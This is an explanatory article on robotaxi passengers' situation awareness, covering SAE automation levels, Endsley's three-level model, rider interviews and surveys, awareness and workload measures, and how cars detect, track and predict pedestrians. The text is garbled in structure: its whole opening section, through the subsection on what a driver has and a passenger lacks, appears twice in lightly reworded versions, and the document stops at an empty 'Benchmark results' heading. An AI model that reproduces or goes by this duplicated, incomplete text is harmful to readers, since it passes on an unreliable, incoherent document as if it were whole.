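# Passenger situational awareness in self-driving cars: cabin displays, alerts and pedestrian detection

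## Why passengers lose track of the road, and why it worries them

In a self-driving car, situation awareness is a passenger's understanding of what is happening around the vehicle. Drivers build this understanding by driving, but passengers in a driverless car have no such task and often have a poor view. Carmakers and researchers try to compensate by showing or announcing in the cabin what the car's sensors have detected, especially pedestrians.

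When a robotaxi, a self-driving car that people hire by the ride, brakes hard halfway down a street, a rider in the back may see nothing that explains why, only the headrest in front of her and a parked van to one side. A child may have stepped out from behind the van, or the software may have mistaken a plastic bag for something solid, which is the kind of error these systems do make. The car may move off again before she can tell which happened.

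People use the word "self-driving" for very different cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, and surveys use simplified versions of its scale. The definitions here follow the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026). A Level 2 car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver stays in control at all times. A Level 3 car does all the driving until it prompts the driver to take over. A Level 4 car drives itself completely under some conditions, and nobody inside has to pay attention. A Level 5 car does so anywhere, at any time. Strictly speaking, only Level 4 and 5 cars are self-driving. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) place the leading robotaxi services, including Waymo in the United States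 and Apollo Go and Pony.ai in China, at Level 4 and see a substantial gap between these and Level 5.

Awareness of the road serves a different purpose at Level 4 than at Level 3. A Level 3 driver who has lost track of the road may have only seconds to recover before taking the wheel, and failing to do so can cause a crash. A robotaxi passenger never has to take the wheel, so losing track of the road does not make the car more likely to hit a pedestrian. It does affect how she feels during the ride and, in the rare case that something goes wrong, how she decides whether to stay in the car.

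### Perceiving, understanding, anticipating

In the late 1980s Mica Endsley, an American engineer who first studied fighter pilots, proposed the account of situation awareness that most researchers still use. It has three levels, which are unrelated to the SAE levels of driving automation. At the first level, a person perceives what is around her. At the second she understands what those things mean for her, and at the third she anticipates what will happen next. A failure at a lower level usually undermines the levels above it.

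The rider behind the headrest perceives the braking and the van but not the child, so she cannot understand why the car stopped. She also has little to go on in guessing whether it will wait or swing out around the van. A glimpse of the child's foot would have explained the stop and helped her predict what the car would do next.

A passenger can also see what is around the car without understanding the situation. A 20-year-old man told Deng and He about a turn where his robotaxi met another one coming the opposite way. Neither moved for what he estimated was ten or twenty minutes, and the screen kept showing that there was a car ahead, which he could already see. He did not know why neither car would give way, or when one of them might. This case is relevant when a designer promises better awareness by drawing the objects a car detects, because such drawings help mainly with perception, the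 lowest of Endsley's levels.

### What a driver has and a passenger lacks

Drivers can follow the road more easily than passengers partly because of where they sit. A driver sees through the whole windshield, while a rider in the back sees through the side windows and the gap between the front headrests. The pedestrians a car needs to respond to are mostly ahead of it, where the rider's view is most limited.

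Unlike a driver, a passenger can read instead of watching the road. Some passengers may still watch it more in a robotaxi than in a taxi. A woman who had taken 20 to 30 rides told Deng and He that she pays more attention to the road in a robotaxi. She said passengers tend to leave that responsibility to a human driver when there is one. For a rider like her, the empty driver's seat is a reason to watch the road, but the view from the cabin limits what she can see.

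Passengers also get less warning of what the car is about to do. A driver who decides to brake is physically ready for it, while a passenger notices only when the car slows, and this lack of warning is one cause of carsickness. An ordinary taxi driver unintentionally gives passengers some warning, by turning his head towards a side street or muttering at a cyclist. A robotaxi rider gets no such cues and relies on a general idea of how the car behaves, which can be wrong. One man who expected his robotaxi to be conservative told Deng and He that he was "really shocked" when it suddenly cut in on another lane.

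Control is the remaining difference, and I suspect no display can make up for it.

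## Why passengers lose track of the road, and why it worries them

In a self-driving car, situation awareness is a passenger's understanding of what is happening around the vehicle. Passengers in a driverless car can't build this understanding by driving, as a driver does, and they often have a poor view. Carmakers and researchers try to compensate by showing or announcing in the cabin what the car's sensors detect, especially pedestrians.

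When a robotaxi, a self-driving car hired by the ride, brakes hard halfway down a street, the rider in the back may see the headrest in front of her and a parked van to one side, but nothing that explains the braking. A child may have stepped out from behind the van, or the software may have mistaken a plastic bag for something solid, a kind of error these systems do make. The car moves off again before she can work out what happened.

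People use "self-driving" for very different cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, and surveys use simplified versions of this scale. The descriptions of Levels 2 to 5 below use wording from AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026). A Level 2 car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver stays in control at all times. A Level 3 car does all the driving until it prompts the driver to take over. A Level 4 car drives itself completely under some conditions, and nobody inside has to pay attention. A Level 5 car does so anywhere, at any time. Only Level 4 and 5 cars are self-driving in the strict sense. Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, place the leading robotaxi services, including Waymo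 in the United States and Apollo Go and Pony.ai in China, at Level 4 and see a substantial gap between these services and Level 5.

Awareness of the road serves a different purpose at Level 4 than at Level 3. A Level 3 driver who has lost track of the road may have only seconds to recover before taking the wheel, and failing to do so can cause a crash. A passenger in a Level 4 robotaxi never has to take the wheel, so her lack of awareness doesn't make the car more likely to hit a pedestrian. It affects how she feels during the ride, and what she does in the rare case that something goes wrong and she must decide whether to stay in the car.

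### Perceiving, understanding, anticipating

Mica Endsley, an American engineer whose early work dealt with fighter pilots, proposed in the late 1980s the account of situation awareness that most researchers still use. It has three levels, which are unrelated to the SAE levels of driving automation. At the first level, a person perceives what is around her. At the second, she understands what those things mean for her, and at the third, she anticipates what will happen next. A failure at a lower level usually leads to failures at the levels above it.

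The rider behind the headrest perceives the braking and the van but not the child, so she cannot understand the stop and has little basis for guessing whether the car will wait or steer around the van. A glimpse of the child's foot would have explained the stop and helped her predict what the car would do next.

A passenger can also see what is around the car without understanding what is happening. A 20-year-old man told Deng and He about a turn where his robotaxi met another one coming the opposite way. Neither moved for what he estimated was ten or twenty minutes. The screen kept showing a car ahead, which he could already see, but he did not know why neither car would give way or when one might. When designers promise better awareness by drawing the objects a car detects, the drawings help mainly with perception, the lowest of Endsley's levels.

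### What a driver has and a passenger lacks

Drivers can keep track of the road more easily than passengers partly because of where they sit. A driver looks through the whole windshield, while a rider in the back sees out the side windows and through the gap between the front headrests. The pedestrians the car has to respond to are mostly ahead of it, where a rider in the back sees least.

Passengers, unlike drivers, can read instead of watching the road. Some may still watch it more in a robotaxi than in a taxi. A woman who had taken 20 to 30 robotaxi rides told Deng and He that she pays more attention to the road in a robotaxi. She said passengers tend to leave that responsibility to a human driver. For a rider like her, the empty front seat is a reason to look, but the view limits what she can see.

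Passengers also get less warning than drivers of what the car is about to do. A driver is physically ready for braking because she decided to brake, but a passenger may notice only when the seat belt tightens. This lack of warning is one cause of carsickness. In an ordinary taxi, the driver unintentionally provides some cues, such as turning his head towards a side street or muttering at a cyclist. A robotaxi rider gets none of these and has to rely on a general idea of how the car behaves, which can be wrong. One man who expected his robotaxi to be conservative told Deng and He that he was "really shocked" when it suddenly cut in.

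The passenger also has no control over the car, and information cannot restore it. A 25-year-old woman in the same interviews spoke of "a sense of helplessness" at being unable to intervene if something went wrong. Telling such a passenger more about the road might calm her by showing that the car has detected the danger, or it might give her more dangers to feel helpless about. The effect depends on what the cabin display shows and when, and needs to be tested by experiment.

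### Feeling safe, trusting the car and being safe

Perceived safety is how safe a passenger feels, while actual risk is how likely a crash is and how bad it would be. Passengers often feel less safe when the risk is higher, but the braking robotaxi shows how easily that feeling can be wrong. If the car stopped for a child, it did exactly what it should have done, yet the rider feels less safe than she did a minute earlier. She would have felt fine if the car had driven smoothly past a child its sensors had missed.

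A third concept is trust, which John Lee and Katrina See described in an influential 2004 review as an attitude, the belief that an automated system will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Perceived safety is closer to a feeling about the present moment, so a rider can trust a car overall and still feel unsafe at a junction.

Unlike a feeling, trust can also be right or wrong, depending on how reliable the system is. Calibrated trust matches the system's reliability, overtrust exceeds it, and undertrust falls short of it. Lee and See added that trust should rise and fall as reliability changes from one situation to another. Passengers' trust does seem to vary with the situation. In an April 2026 survey of 666 US adults by DHM Research, which Neiss reports, people were most comfortable with driverless cars where speed limits are low and least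 comfortable in snow or ice. One of the riders whom Deng and He interviewed trusted robotaxis more in sunshine, because rain would affect the cameras and sensors. Another avoided them where there were many pedestrians. Their reasons sound sensible, but judging whether their trust is calibrated requires data on how the cars actually perform in rain or in crowds, which interviews cannot provide.

Overtrust is dangerous in a driver at Level 2 or 3 because she stops supervising a car that needs supervision. A passenger's trust has less effect on safety. She can decline the ride, watch the road or call for help, but otherwise the car drives the same whatever she thinks of it. A cabin display can therefore make passengers feel much safer without changing the risk, which counts as a success only if they were too afraid to begin with.

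### How researchers measure awareness

The most direct method is to ask people what they know. In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, the experimenter freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screens, and asks questions such as where the nearest pedestrian is, whether she is walking towards the road, and whether the car will have to stop. The experimenter then scores the share of answers that match the simulation, and can write separate questions to test perceiving, understanding and anticipating. However, experimenters cannot freeze a real street, the interruptions break up the ride, and a participant who has answered one question about pedestrians will probably start looking for them.

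The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, asks people to rate themselves instead. The British psychologist R. M. Taylor devised it for aircrew around 1990. In the full version a participant gives ten ratings from 1 to 7 after the task. Three concern the demand that the situation made on attention: how unstable, how complex and how variable it was. Four concern the supply of attention, such as how alert the person was and how much mental capacity she had to spare. The last three concern understanding, meaning how much information she had, how good it was and how familiar the situation felt. The score is

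SA = U − (D − S)

where U, D and S are the sums for understanding, demand and supply. It can run from −14 to 46. The idea behind the subtraction is that a situation eats into awareness only so far as it asks for more attention than the person has to give.

For example, two riders might travel down the same street. One looks at her phone, finds the street quiet, and rates understanding at 15, demand at 6 and supply at 20, so her score is 15 − (6 − 20) = 29. The other notices the van, a cyclist and the child. She gives the same ratings for understanding and supply, but she found the street busy and rates demand at 14, so her score is 15 − (14 − 20) = 21. The second rider saw more but is scored as less aware, whereas SAGAT would rank her as more aware.

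Although the example is artificial, rewording the questions would not remove the weakness it shows, because people cannot lower their ratings for things they never noticed. A self-rating measures how well someone feels she is following events, and that feeling is partly confidence and partly calm. This makes SART especially doubtful as a way to evaluate cabin displays. A passenger looking at a screen full of neatly outlined pedestrians has good reason to rate the quantity and quality of her information highly, even if she could not say a moment later where any of them stood.

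Many studies of automated vehicles measure perceived safety by asking participants to rate themselves on four pairs of opposite words: anxious and relaxed, agitated and calm, unsafe and safe, and timid and confident. Each rating runs from −3 to +3 in seven steps, with 0 as neutral, and the researcher averages the four. Only one pair is explicitly about safety, so the scale measures composure at least as much as judgement about danger.

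Researchers can measure workload, the mental effort a task requires, with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. It has six scales, each running from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, the person's own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers average the scores, with or without weights. They use it here to check how much effort a display demands, since a display that raises awareness by making passengers work for it takes away some of the benefit of not driving. A low score is ambiguous because it may mean either that the display was easy to read or that passengers didn't read it.

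### What people say they fear

Most people who answer surveys about self-driving cars have never been in one. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 5% said yes when asked "Do you ever ride in a driverless car". Asked how comfortable they would be in one, 43% answered "not at all", 28% "not too comfortable", and 7% "very" or "extremely". People in other countries are wary too. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most uneasy about driverless cars, at 73%.

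The most common fear is that the car will malfunction. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's 2025 survey, 80.6% of US drivers were very or extremely concerned about malfunction at Level 5, compared with 47.2% at Level 2. Cost came next, at 71.7%, followed by hacking, at 68.1%. The market-research firm JD Power surveyed 2,898 US vehicle owners in April 2026 for *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026). Their leading worry was personal safety (60%), followed by the handling of emergencies (58%) and bad weather and heavy traffic (51%). The worry about emergencies is the most relevant to back-seat passengers, because that is when a taxi passenger would look to the driver. Lisa Boor, a director at JD Power, concludes that the cars must "clearly communicate what they are doing", which is reasonable, though the survey did not test whether communication would help.

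People have become more familiar with the idea of self-driving cars, but not much more comfortable with it. JD Power found that the share of people who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% in 2024 to 58% in 2026, while its confidence index was 39 out of 100 in both years. Puma, in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*, reports on a January 2025 survey by AAA, the American motoring organisation, in which 13% of US drivers said they would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle. That was up from 9% a year earlier, but the increase is within the survey's margin of error of 4.4 points. Six in ten drivers were still afraid, and 53% would not choose a robotaxi. Over a longer period, attitudes have become less favourable. The AAA Foundation reports that trust in Levels 4 and 5 declined between 2019 and 2025, as did comfort with a Level 5 robotaxi. In a Gallup poll covered by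 the Miami Herald, 13% of Americans regarded driverless vehicles as the safest option, down from 18% in 2018.

In the AAA Foundation's data, comfort with fully automated subways and trains rose over the same six years, even though a subway passenger has no forward view and no controls. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people fear what they cannot see or control. Perhaps the difference is that a train on rails can do very little that would surprise anyone and doesn't share its track with pedestrians. If so, the fear depends less on whether passengers can see ahead than on how many things might be happening there.

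People who have ridden in a self-driving car answer very differently from those who haven't. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* found an eightfold gap between the two groups. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* also found a wide gap in a larger survey of 8,567 US adults from February and March 2026, as did JD Power in 2024.

| Survey | What the figure counts | Have ridden | Have not ridden |
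|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2026 | Very or extremely comfortable with riding | 40% | 5% |
| Batur and Pendyala, 2026 | Somewhat or very comfortable with riding alone | 72% | 21% |
| JD Power, 2024 | Confident in the technology | 76% | 20% |

Some of the gap in the table between riders and non-riders must come from who chooses to ride. Batur and Pendyala found that 12.8% of adults aged 25 to 44 had ridden in a self-driving car, against 1.1% of those aged 65 and over, and 10.2% of men against 4.1% of women. Riders were also richer and more educated. All these groups report more comfort with the cars in general, so a gap would appear even if the ride changed nobody's mind. People who are afraid of the cars also avoid riding in them. Only a survey that questioned the same people before and after a first ride could separate these effects, and the three surveys in the table compare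 different people.

Living in a city with robotaxis may raise people's confidence in them, even without a ride. JD Power put confidence at 34% among people who had not ridden but lived in such cities, compared with 20% in the general population. Even so, MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) describes a survey of 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, in which most remained sceptical of the cars' safety and only 5% had recently used one.

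Three in four of Batur and Pendyala's respondents wanted to be able to take over manually if something went wrong, and people who had ridden in a self-driving car wanted this just as much as people who had not. But riders were about three times as likely as non-riders to say they would cross the street more readily in front of a self-driving car than a human-driven one. This overtrust is more dangerous than anything a passenger can do from the back seat.

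Even people familiar with robotaxis complain about the braking. In 2023, JD Power surveyed 408 residents of Phoenix and San Francisco who had ridden in a robotaxi or seen one. Those who thought robotaxis drove worse than humans mentioned abrupt and unnecessary stopping, along with collisions. A person who could not see why the car stopped cannot easily judge whether the stop was necessary. Some of the stops were surely pointless, but others may have had a reason that was out of sight.

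### Robotaxi users in China

Surveys record how many people worry but give little detail about what a worried rider goes through. To find out, Deng and He interviewed 18 people in China who had paid for rides on public roads. The interviews took place by voice call in October and November 2025 and averaged a little under an hour. All participants had ridden within the previous six months, and the researchers asked for screenshots or trip records as evidence. Participants were 19 to 29 years old and had taken anywhere from one ride to more than a hundred. Sixteen had used Apollo Go, run by the internet company Baidu. Deng and He then took 22 rides themselves in three cities, twelve by the first author alone and ten together, in varied traffic and weather, and kept diaries.

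A sample of 18 young volunteers, recruited through social media and word of mouth, cannot show how common an opinion is, and it leaves out older passengers and anyone too frightened to try. It is much more useful for studying how opinions form.

Riders disagreed about safety. Some doubted that a robotaxi could match human reflexes in an emergency, and one wondered whether its programmers even had driving licences. Others felt safer than with a human driver. One woman, who disliked being driven late at night by men who sped through yellow lights, found the slow, cautious robotaxi reassuring. Another rider remembered late-night arguments with taxi drivers, which can't happen in a car without a driver. However, in a US survey reported by InsideEVs, 56% of women living where Waymo operates and 69% of women elsewhere were more concerned about the technology than about harassment or assault by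 human drivers.

Individual riders also had mixed views. The 25-year-old who spoke of helplessness also called the overall process "very safe and quite strict", because the car would not start until she had buckled up and warned her of traffic approaching from behind as she got out. A woman who had taken 67 rides thought that the car could not judge, as a human driver can, whether a pedestrian means to cross, but she kept using it. A single score between −3 and +3 would show both women as mildly positive and hide their mixed views.

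On her second ride, the 25-year-old saw the words "sensor lost" on the dashboard in front of the steering wheel and did not know what they meant. "If I were more nervous, it could actually be quite scary," she told the researchers. The leading services combine cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, so that one kind of sensor can cover for another. The loss may therefore have mattered very little, but she had no way to know that. In Endsley's terms, she perceived the message without understanding it, which left her worse off than if the dashboard had been blank.

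The first author panicked and wanted to get out when her robotaxi began to move abnormally slowly. She looked for an emergency button but couldn't see one. Eventually she found a phone icon on the screen and reached customer service, and a remote safety driver took over and stopped the car. Nobody told her afterwards what had happened. The authors then checked other vehicles for emergency features. Pony.ai's cars had an SOS button above the front passenger seat, but the authors found nothing in the cabin that mentioned it. To release the door in an emergency, passengers were supposed to press a button according to a safety video, but pull the handle twice according to the sign on the door. Several interviewees wanted emergency help to be easier to find, and one asked for a physical button that would work without a network. Two authors looking for faults will find more of them than an ordinary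 rider does, but the first author's panic came before the inspection and prompted it.

More than anything else, the riders asked for explanations. Most of those who wanted them wanted them when something seemed abnormal, such as a long wait or a sudden stop, though a few would also have liked to hear about ordinary lane changes. The rider with 67 rides had noticed that the car sometimes announced that traffic was "a bit complex", always in the same words. "If it suddenly stops, it should tell me why," said a man who had taken more than a hundred rides. He still wanted explanations despite his experience, although he said his early worries about lost signal or a flat battery had faded after many trips without trouble.

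### Riders who fall asleep

Other passengers have stopped wondering what the car is doing. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) opens with Ditto Kasendar, who fell asleep while riding home late at night from a friend's birthday party. He woke to Los Angeles firefighters opening the door and asking whether he was all right.

Falling asleep in a robotaxi is more convincing evidence that a passenger feels safe than a questionnaire answer, though the late hour and a party may have contributed. It also fits what Deng and He heard about the robotaxi as a half-private room, where people feel free to do as they like because there is no driver to mind. One anecdote can't show how many passengers fall asleep. Those who do aren't reckless, since passengers don't have to do anything while a Level 4 car drives, and people have always slept in taxis. Kasendar's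 sleeping doesn't show that he trusted the car too much, because that depends on how reliable the car was.

He had no situation awareness at any of Endsley's levels, but this did not matter until the door opened. A passenger who wakes in a stationary car with strangers leaning in needs to know immediately where he is, why the car has stopped and whether it is about to move again.

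## How the car decides that something is a person

A cabin display can show a rider only what the car's software has detected. Before a pedestrian can appear on the screen, sensors must pick up light or radio waves from the person, and a neural network must turn those measurements into a labelled box. A tracking program then links the boxes over time, and a prediction model estimates where the person is going. The car can lose the pedestrian at any of these stages. Some newer driving systems do not use labelled boxes.

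### What the sensors measure

A camera records the colour and brightness of the light that reaches it. It captures clothing, posture and the direction of a face, so it is the best sensor for telling a child from a fire hydrant. It works less well in darkness and low sun because it depends on light from other sources. It also doesn't measure distance, so the software estimates that from clues such as the child's size in the image.

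Lidar measures distance directly, by timing a laser pulse:

d = c × t / 2

Here d is the distance, c is the speed of light and t is the time until the reflection returns. We divide by two because the pulse travels out and back, so a reflection that returns after 200 nanoseconds came from something 30 metres away. Many thousands of pulses give a cloud of points that traces the shapes around the car, by day or night. The beams spread apart as they travel, so a child twice as far away returns only about a quarter as many points, for example 80 at 10 metres, 20 at 20 metres and 5 at 40. Five points show that something is there, but they could as easily come from a post. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), a review of vehicle sensors, notes that heavy rain and fog also interfere with lidar.

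Radar uses radio waves, which get through rain, fog and snow much better than light does. It measures speed as well as distance, because movement shifts the frequency of the returning wave. But according to *A Survey of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception for Embodied AI* (2025), radar's points are even sparser than lidar's and describe outlines poorly. The speed measurement also covers only movement towards or away from the car, so it reveals little about a child walking straight across the road.

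A thermal camera records the heat that objects give off, so a person stands out against a cold street at night, even without lighting. But the image is coarse and has no colour, and on a hot afternoon the road can be as warm as skin. Not every robotaxi has a thermal camera. Waymo (2026) describes the sensors of its sixth-generation system as 17-megapixel cameras, lidar, radar and microphones that pick up sirens, and doesn't mention a thermal camera.

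### Combining the readings

The simplest way to combine sensors is to run a separate detector on each and merge the results. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) uses this approach for pedestrians, weighting the camera and lidar scores according to the conditions. The alternative is to merge the sensors' measurements before running a detector. This can reveal a person when a faint shape in the camera image and three stray lidar points would each be too weak to count alone.

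Combining sensors helps most when one detects what the other misses. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, measured how often that happens. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and noted which of the two found each object. Both found 28.4% of the pedestrians. The camera detector alone found another 13.7% and the lidar detector alone another 20.8%, which is a good reason to use both. Neither found the remaining 37.1%.

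That last figure is higher than it would be if the two detectors' misses were unrelated. The camera detector missed 57.9% of pedestrians and the lidar detector missed 50.8%, so by chance both would have missed 0.579 × 0.508, or about 29%. Some pedestrians are evidently hard for both sensors to detect, presumably because they are far away or partly hidden, as when a van blocks both sensors' view of a child.

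The 37% miss rate for pedestrians is likely higher than that of robotaxis in service, because the researchers used published research models, included people more than 50 metres away, and counted a badly placed box as a miss. For objects of all kinds, the share that neither detector found rose from 5.2% within 10 metres to 58.3% beyond 50.

Companies disagree about how many kinds of sensor a car needs. Tesla uses cameras alone. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that better AI cannot make up for what the sensors miss. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the nuScenes figures support him at least for pedestrians, since a fifth of them were found by lidar but not by the camera detector.

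### A box, a class and a score

*STELLAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector developed at Waymo that merges the sensors' measurements early. It first converts them all into one map of the street seen from above. Lidar points are easy to place on the map because they already have positions. For camera images, the network estimates how far away each part of the picture is and uses that distance to place it on the map. It adds the radar readings, then processes the combined map with a transformer, the type of neural network also used in chatbots. The input covers the present and three earlier moments, which helps with partly hidden objects because the sensors view them from slightly different angles as the car moves.

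The network then separates the parts of the map that contain objects from the background and marks the likely centre of each object. For each centre, it produces a box described by three numbers for position, three for size and one for the direction the object faces. It also gives the box a class, such as pedestrian, and a score.

The score indicates how strongly the measurements resemble the pedestrians in the training data, so a score of 0.8 does not mean there is an 80% chance that the box contains a person. Engineers can adjust scores so that they work as probabilities, but only by checking them against many cases where they know the right answer.

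Semantic segmentation finds people by giving every pixel in an image a class, instead of drawing boxes. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues, 2026) uses a segmentation model with classes for roads, vehicles, pedestrians, signs, lights, sky, vegetation and buildings. The child becomes a patch of "pedestrian" pixels roughly his shape. Many experimental displays use segmentation because it lets designers colour in a person on a video image. But the patch doesn't include a distance, and three children walking arm in arm merge into one patch. Separating them takes a further step called instance segmentation.

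Both methods have to find a person as well as identify them as one, and finding seems to be harder. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) reports results for SAM3, a general-purpose segmentation model from Meta, on 25,678 pedestrians in street scenes. SAM3 marked 77.1% of them as pedestrians and 2.4% as something else, and it missed the other 20.5%.

### Where to set the threshold

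A detector produces many low-scoring candidate boxes, and the software has to discard those below a confidence threshold. To choose the threshold, engineers need to know how many of the boxes are correct, which requires a rule for what counts as correct.

The usual rule is overlap, or intersection over union. It divides the space that the predicted box and the true box share by the total space that they cover together:

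IoU = shared space / total space covered

The overlap between two boxes is scored from 0, if they don't touch, to 1, if they are identical. Suppose a pedestrian fills a box 60 centimetres wide, and the detector draws a box of the same size 20 centimetres to one side. The boxes share 40 centimetres of width and together cover 80, so the overlap is 0.5. Many tests require an overlap of at least 0.5 for a pedestrian, so an error of 21 centimetres would count as a miss, although the extra centimetre would rarely affect the driving.

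Recall is the share of pedestrians that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its "pedestrian" boxes that contain a pedestrian. Adjusting the detector's threshold to improve one tends to worsen the other, as an invented example shows. A car passes 100 pedestrians and 10,000 other objects, such as bins, signs and bushes, and its engineers try two thresholds.

| Invented example | Low threshold | High threshold |
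|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98% | 92% |
| Share of other objects mistaken for people | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Pedestrians found | 98 | 92 |
| Pedestrians missed | 2 | 8 |
| False alarms | 50 | 5 |
| Precision | 66% | 95% |

With the low threshold, the detector mistakes only one in 200 of the other objects for pedestrians, but a third of the "pedestrians" it reports are not people, because other objects outnumber pedestrians a hundred to one. With the high threshold, it raises 45 fewer false alarms but misses six more people.

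Missing a person is much worse than braking for a bin, which is a reason to keep the threshold low. But a car that repeatedly braked for people who weren't there would be unpleasant to ride in, and the car behind might hit it. Engineers can compromise by having the car slow a little for a doubtful detection and brake hard only for a strong one. They can also set a higher threshold for the screen than for the brakes, to keep false detections off the display. A rider may then sometimes feel the car slow for someone the screen doesn't show.

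Researchers who compare detectors usually avoid picking a threshold. They try all of them, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve, which they call average precision:

AP = ∫ p(r) dr, from r = 0 to r = 1

Here p(r) is the precision at recall r. A perfect detector scores 1, or 100 if the researchers use percentages. Average precision reflects both the share of pedestrians the detector finds and the share of its detections that are real pedestrians, so a score of 80 does not mean that it finds 80% of pedestrians.

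### From one frame to the next

A detection describes a single moment. To tell whether a child is walking or standing, the car has to match the box around the child in this frame to the child's box in the last one. A typical tracker first predicts where each object should be now, often by assuming that it has kept the same speed and direction. It then pairs these predictions with the new boxes, corrects its estimates, and starts a new track for any box left over. If a track has no matching box, the tracker can assume for a while that the person is still there and keep predicting their position.

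The result is something like an entry in Waymo's public motion dataset. According to *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025), each entry records an identity number, type, position, size, heading and velocity ten times a second.

Trackers often lose people during long gaps in detection. *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados, 2026) tested seven trackers on the same pedestrian detections, recorded by a robot on a university campus. After one second without a detection, the best tracker still had the right person in the right place in 45.4% of cases, the second-best in 37.0%, and the other five in less than 1%. This is partly because some trackers are designed to stop reporting a person quickly to avoid giving a wrong position. Several of them recognised the person again afterwards. One kept a valid position through only about 0.2%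 of half-second gaps but restored the right identity after 78.9% of them. The percentages may not apply to cars, because crowds on a campus move differently from people crossing a road, but a child who passes behind a van creates the same kind of gap.

Tracking also gives the car more than one chance to detect each person. With the high threshold in the invented example, the detector misses 8% of pedestrians in a single frame. If misses in different frames were independent, the probability of missing the same person three times in a row would be 0.08 × 0.08 × 0.08, or about one in 2,000. At ten frames a second, the car would then almost always detect a person within 0.3 seconds.

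But frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same picture. If the detector missed the child because the van hid his legs, the van will still hide them in the next frame. In the extreme case, the detector misses the same eight people out of 100 in all three frames, so checking again doesn't help. Real detectors miss between one person in 2,000 and eight in 100, depending on the cause of the misses. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for automated driving, contrasts errors caused by falling rain, which can vary independently from frame to frame, with errors caused by a badly reflecting surface, which recur every time.

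Many causes of missed pedestrians last for a while. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that detectors miss people more often when an obstacle hides any of their joints, when they stand with their legs together, and when they are side-on to the camera. The last two are common among the pedestrians a car most needs to detect, because people waiting at the kerb often have their legs together and people crossing in front of the car are side-on to it.

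*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle and found that collisions depended much more on how long each detection failure lasted than on the overall share of frames with a detection. A car can avoid a collision with a detector that fails every other frame, but may crash if the detector works perfectly for a minute and then fails for two seconds.

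Repeated checks also help reduce false alarms, but they take time. If the software waits for a third frame before it confirms a new pedestrian, the delay is 0.2 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels almost three metres in that time. Passengers may feel the delay as harder braking.

### Where the person will go next

Once the software has a track, it can estimate a path. The simplest method extends the child's current movement in a straight line, which works for someone already halfway across the road but not for someone standing at the kerb. To improve on this, intention prediction also uses posture, head direction and the surroundings. Full driving systems usually predict several possible paths and assign a probability to each, but much of the research addresses the simpler question of whether a person will cross.

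In the standard test, which *TrajFusionNet+* (2026) follows, a model gets about half a second of video and must predict whether the pedestrian will cross one to two seconds later. The two most popular datasets are JAAD, which has 346 short clips, and PIE, a larger set filmed entirely in Toronto in clear weather.

Accuracy on these datasets overstates how well models predict crossing. The model in *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026) was right 91% of the time on the full JAAD set. Its precision was 74% and its recall 78%, so about a quarter of the people it expected to cross did not, and it missed more than a fifth of the actual crossings. The full set includes many people who have nothing to do with crossing, such as those walking along the pavement, and correctly predicting that they won't cross raises a model's accuracy.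 The model in *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (2025) reached 93% accuracy on the full set but only 74% on the part of JAAD that leaves those people out.

These results don't settle whether the rider in Deng and He's study who had taken 67 rides was right to doubt the car's judgement of pedestrians, because human drivers did not take the same test. They do suggest that a display showing "this person will cross" would often be wrong.

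### Avoiding something without naming it

A car can steer around an object without identifying it. Lidar shows that something solid is taking up space, which is nearly enough information to avoid hitting it. Many systems therefore calculate occupancy as well as a list of objects. They divide the space around the car into small cells and estimate which ones contain something. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (Sadat, Casas and colleagues, 2020) describes a planner that uses predicted occupancy directly to score paths, so that a path through space that is likely to be full scores worse than a path around it. Tesla presented its own occupancy network in 2022. The trade site 42how (2022) explained it partly as a way to handle objects that are missing from the training data, which a detector with a fixed list of classes may overlook.

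If the car doesn't classify an object, however, it loses most of its ability to predict what the object will do. A child standing at the kerb and a postbox beside him take up similar amounts of space, and neither is moving. The car should slow for the child because children sometimes run into the road, but it can account for that risk only if it has classified him as a pedestrian. *MP3* (2021) also estimates a velocity for occupied space, which helps once the child starts to run, but by then the car has lost the time it could have used to slow down gently.

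Occupancy detection lets the car stop in time, but the display can show only a grey lump, so the passenger can't tell what the car has detected.

### Benchmark results

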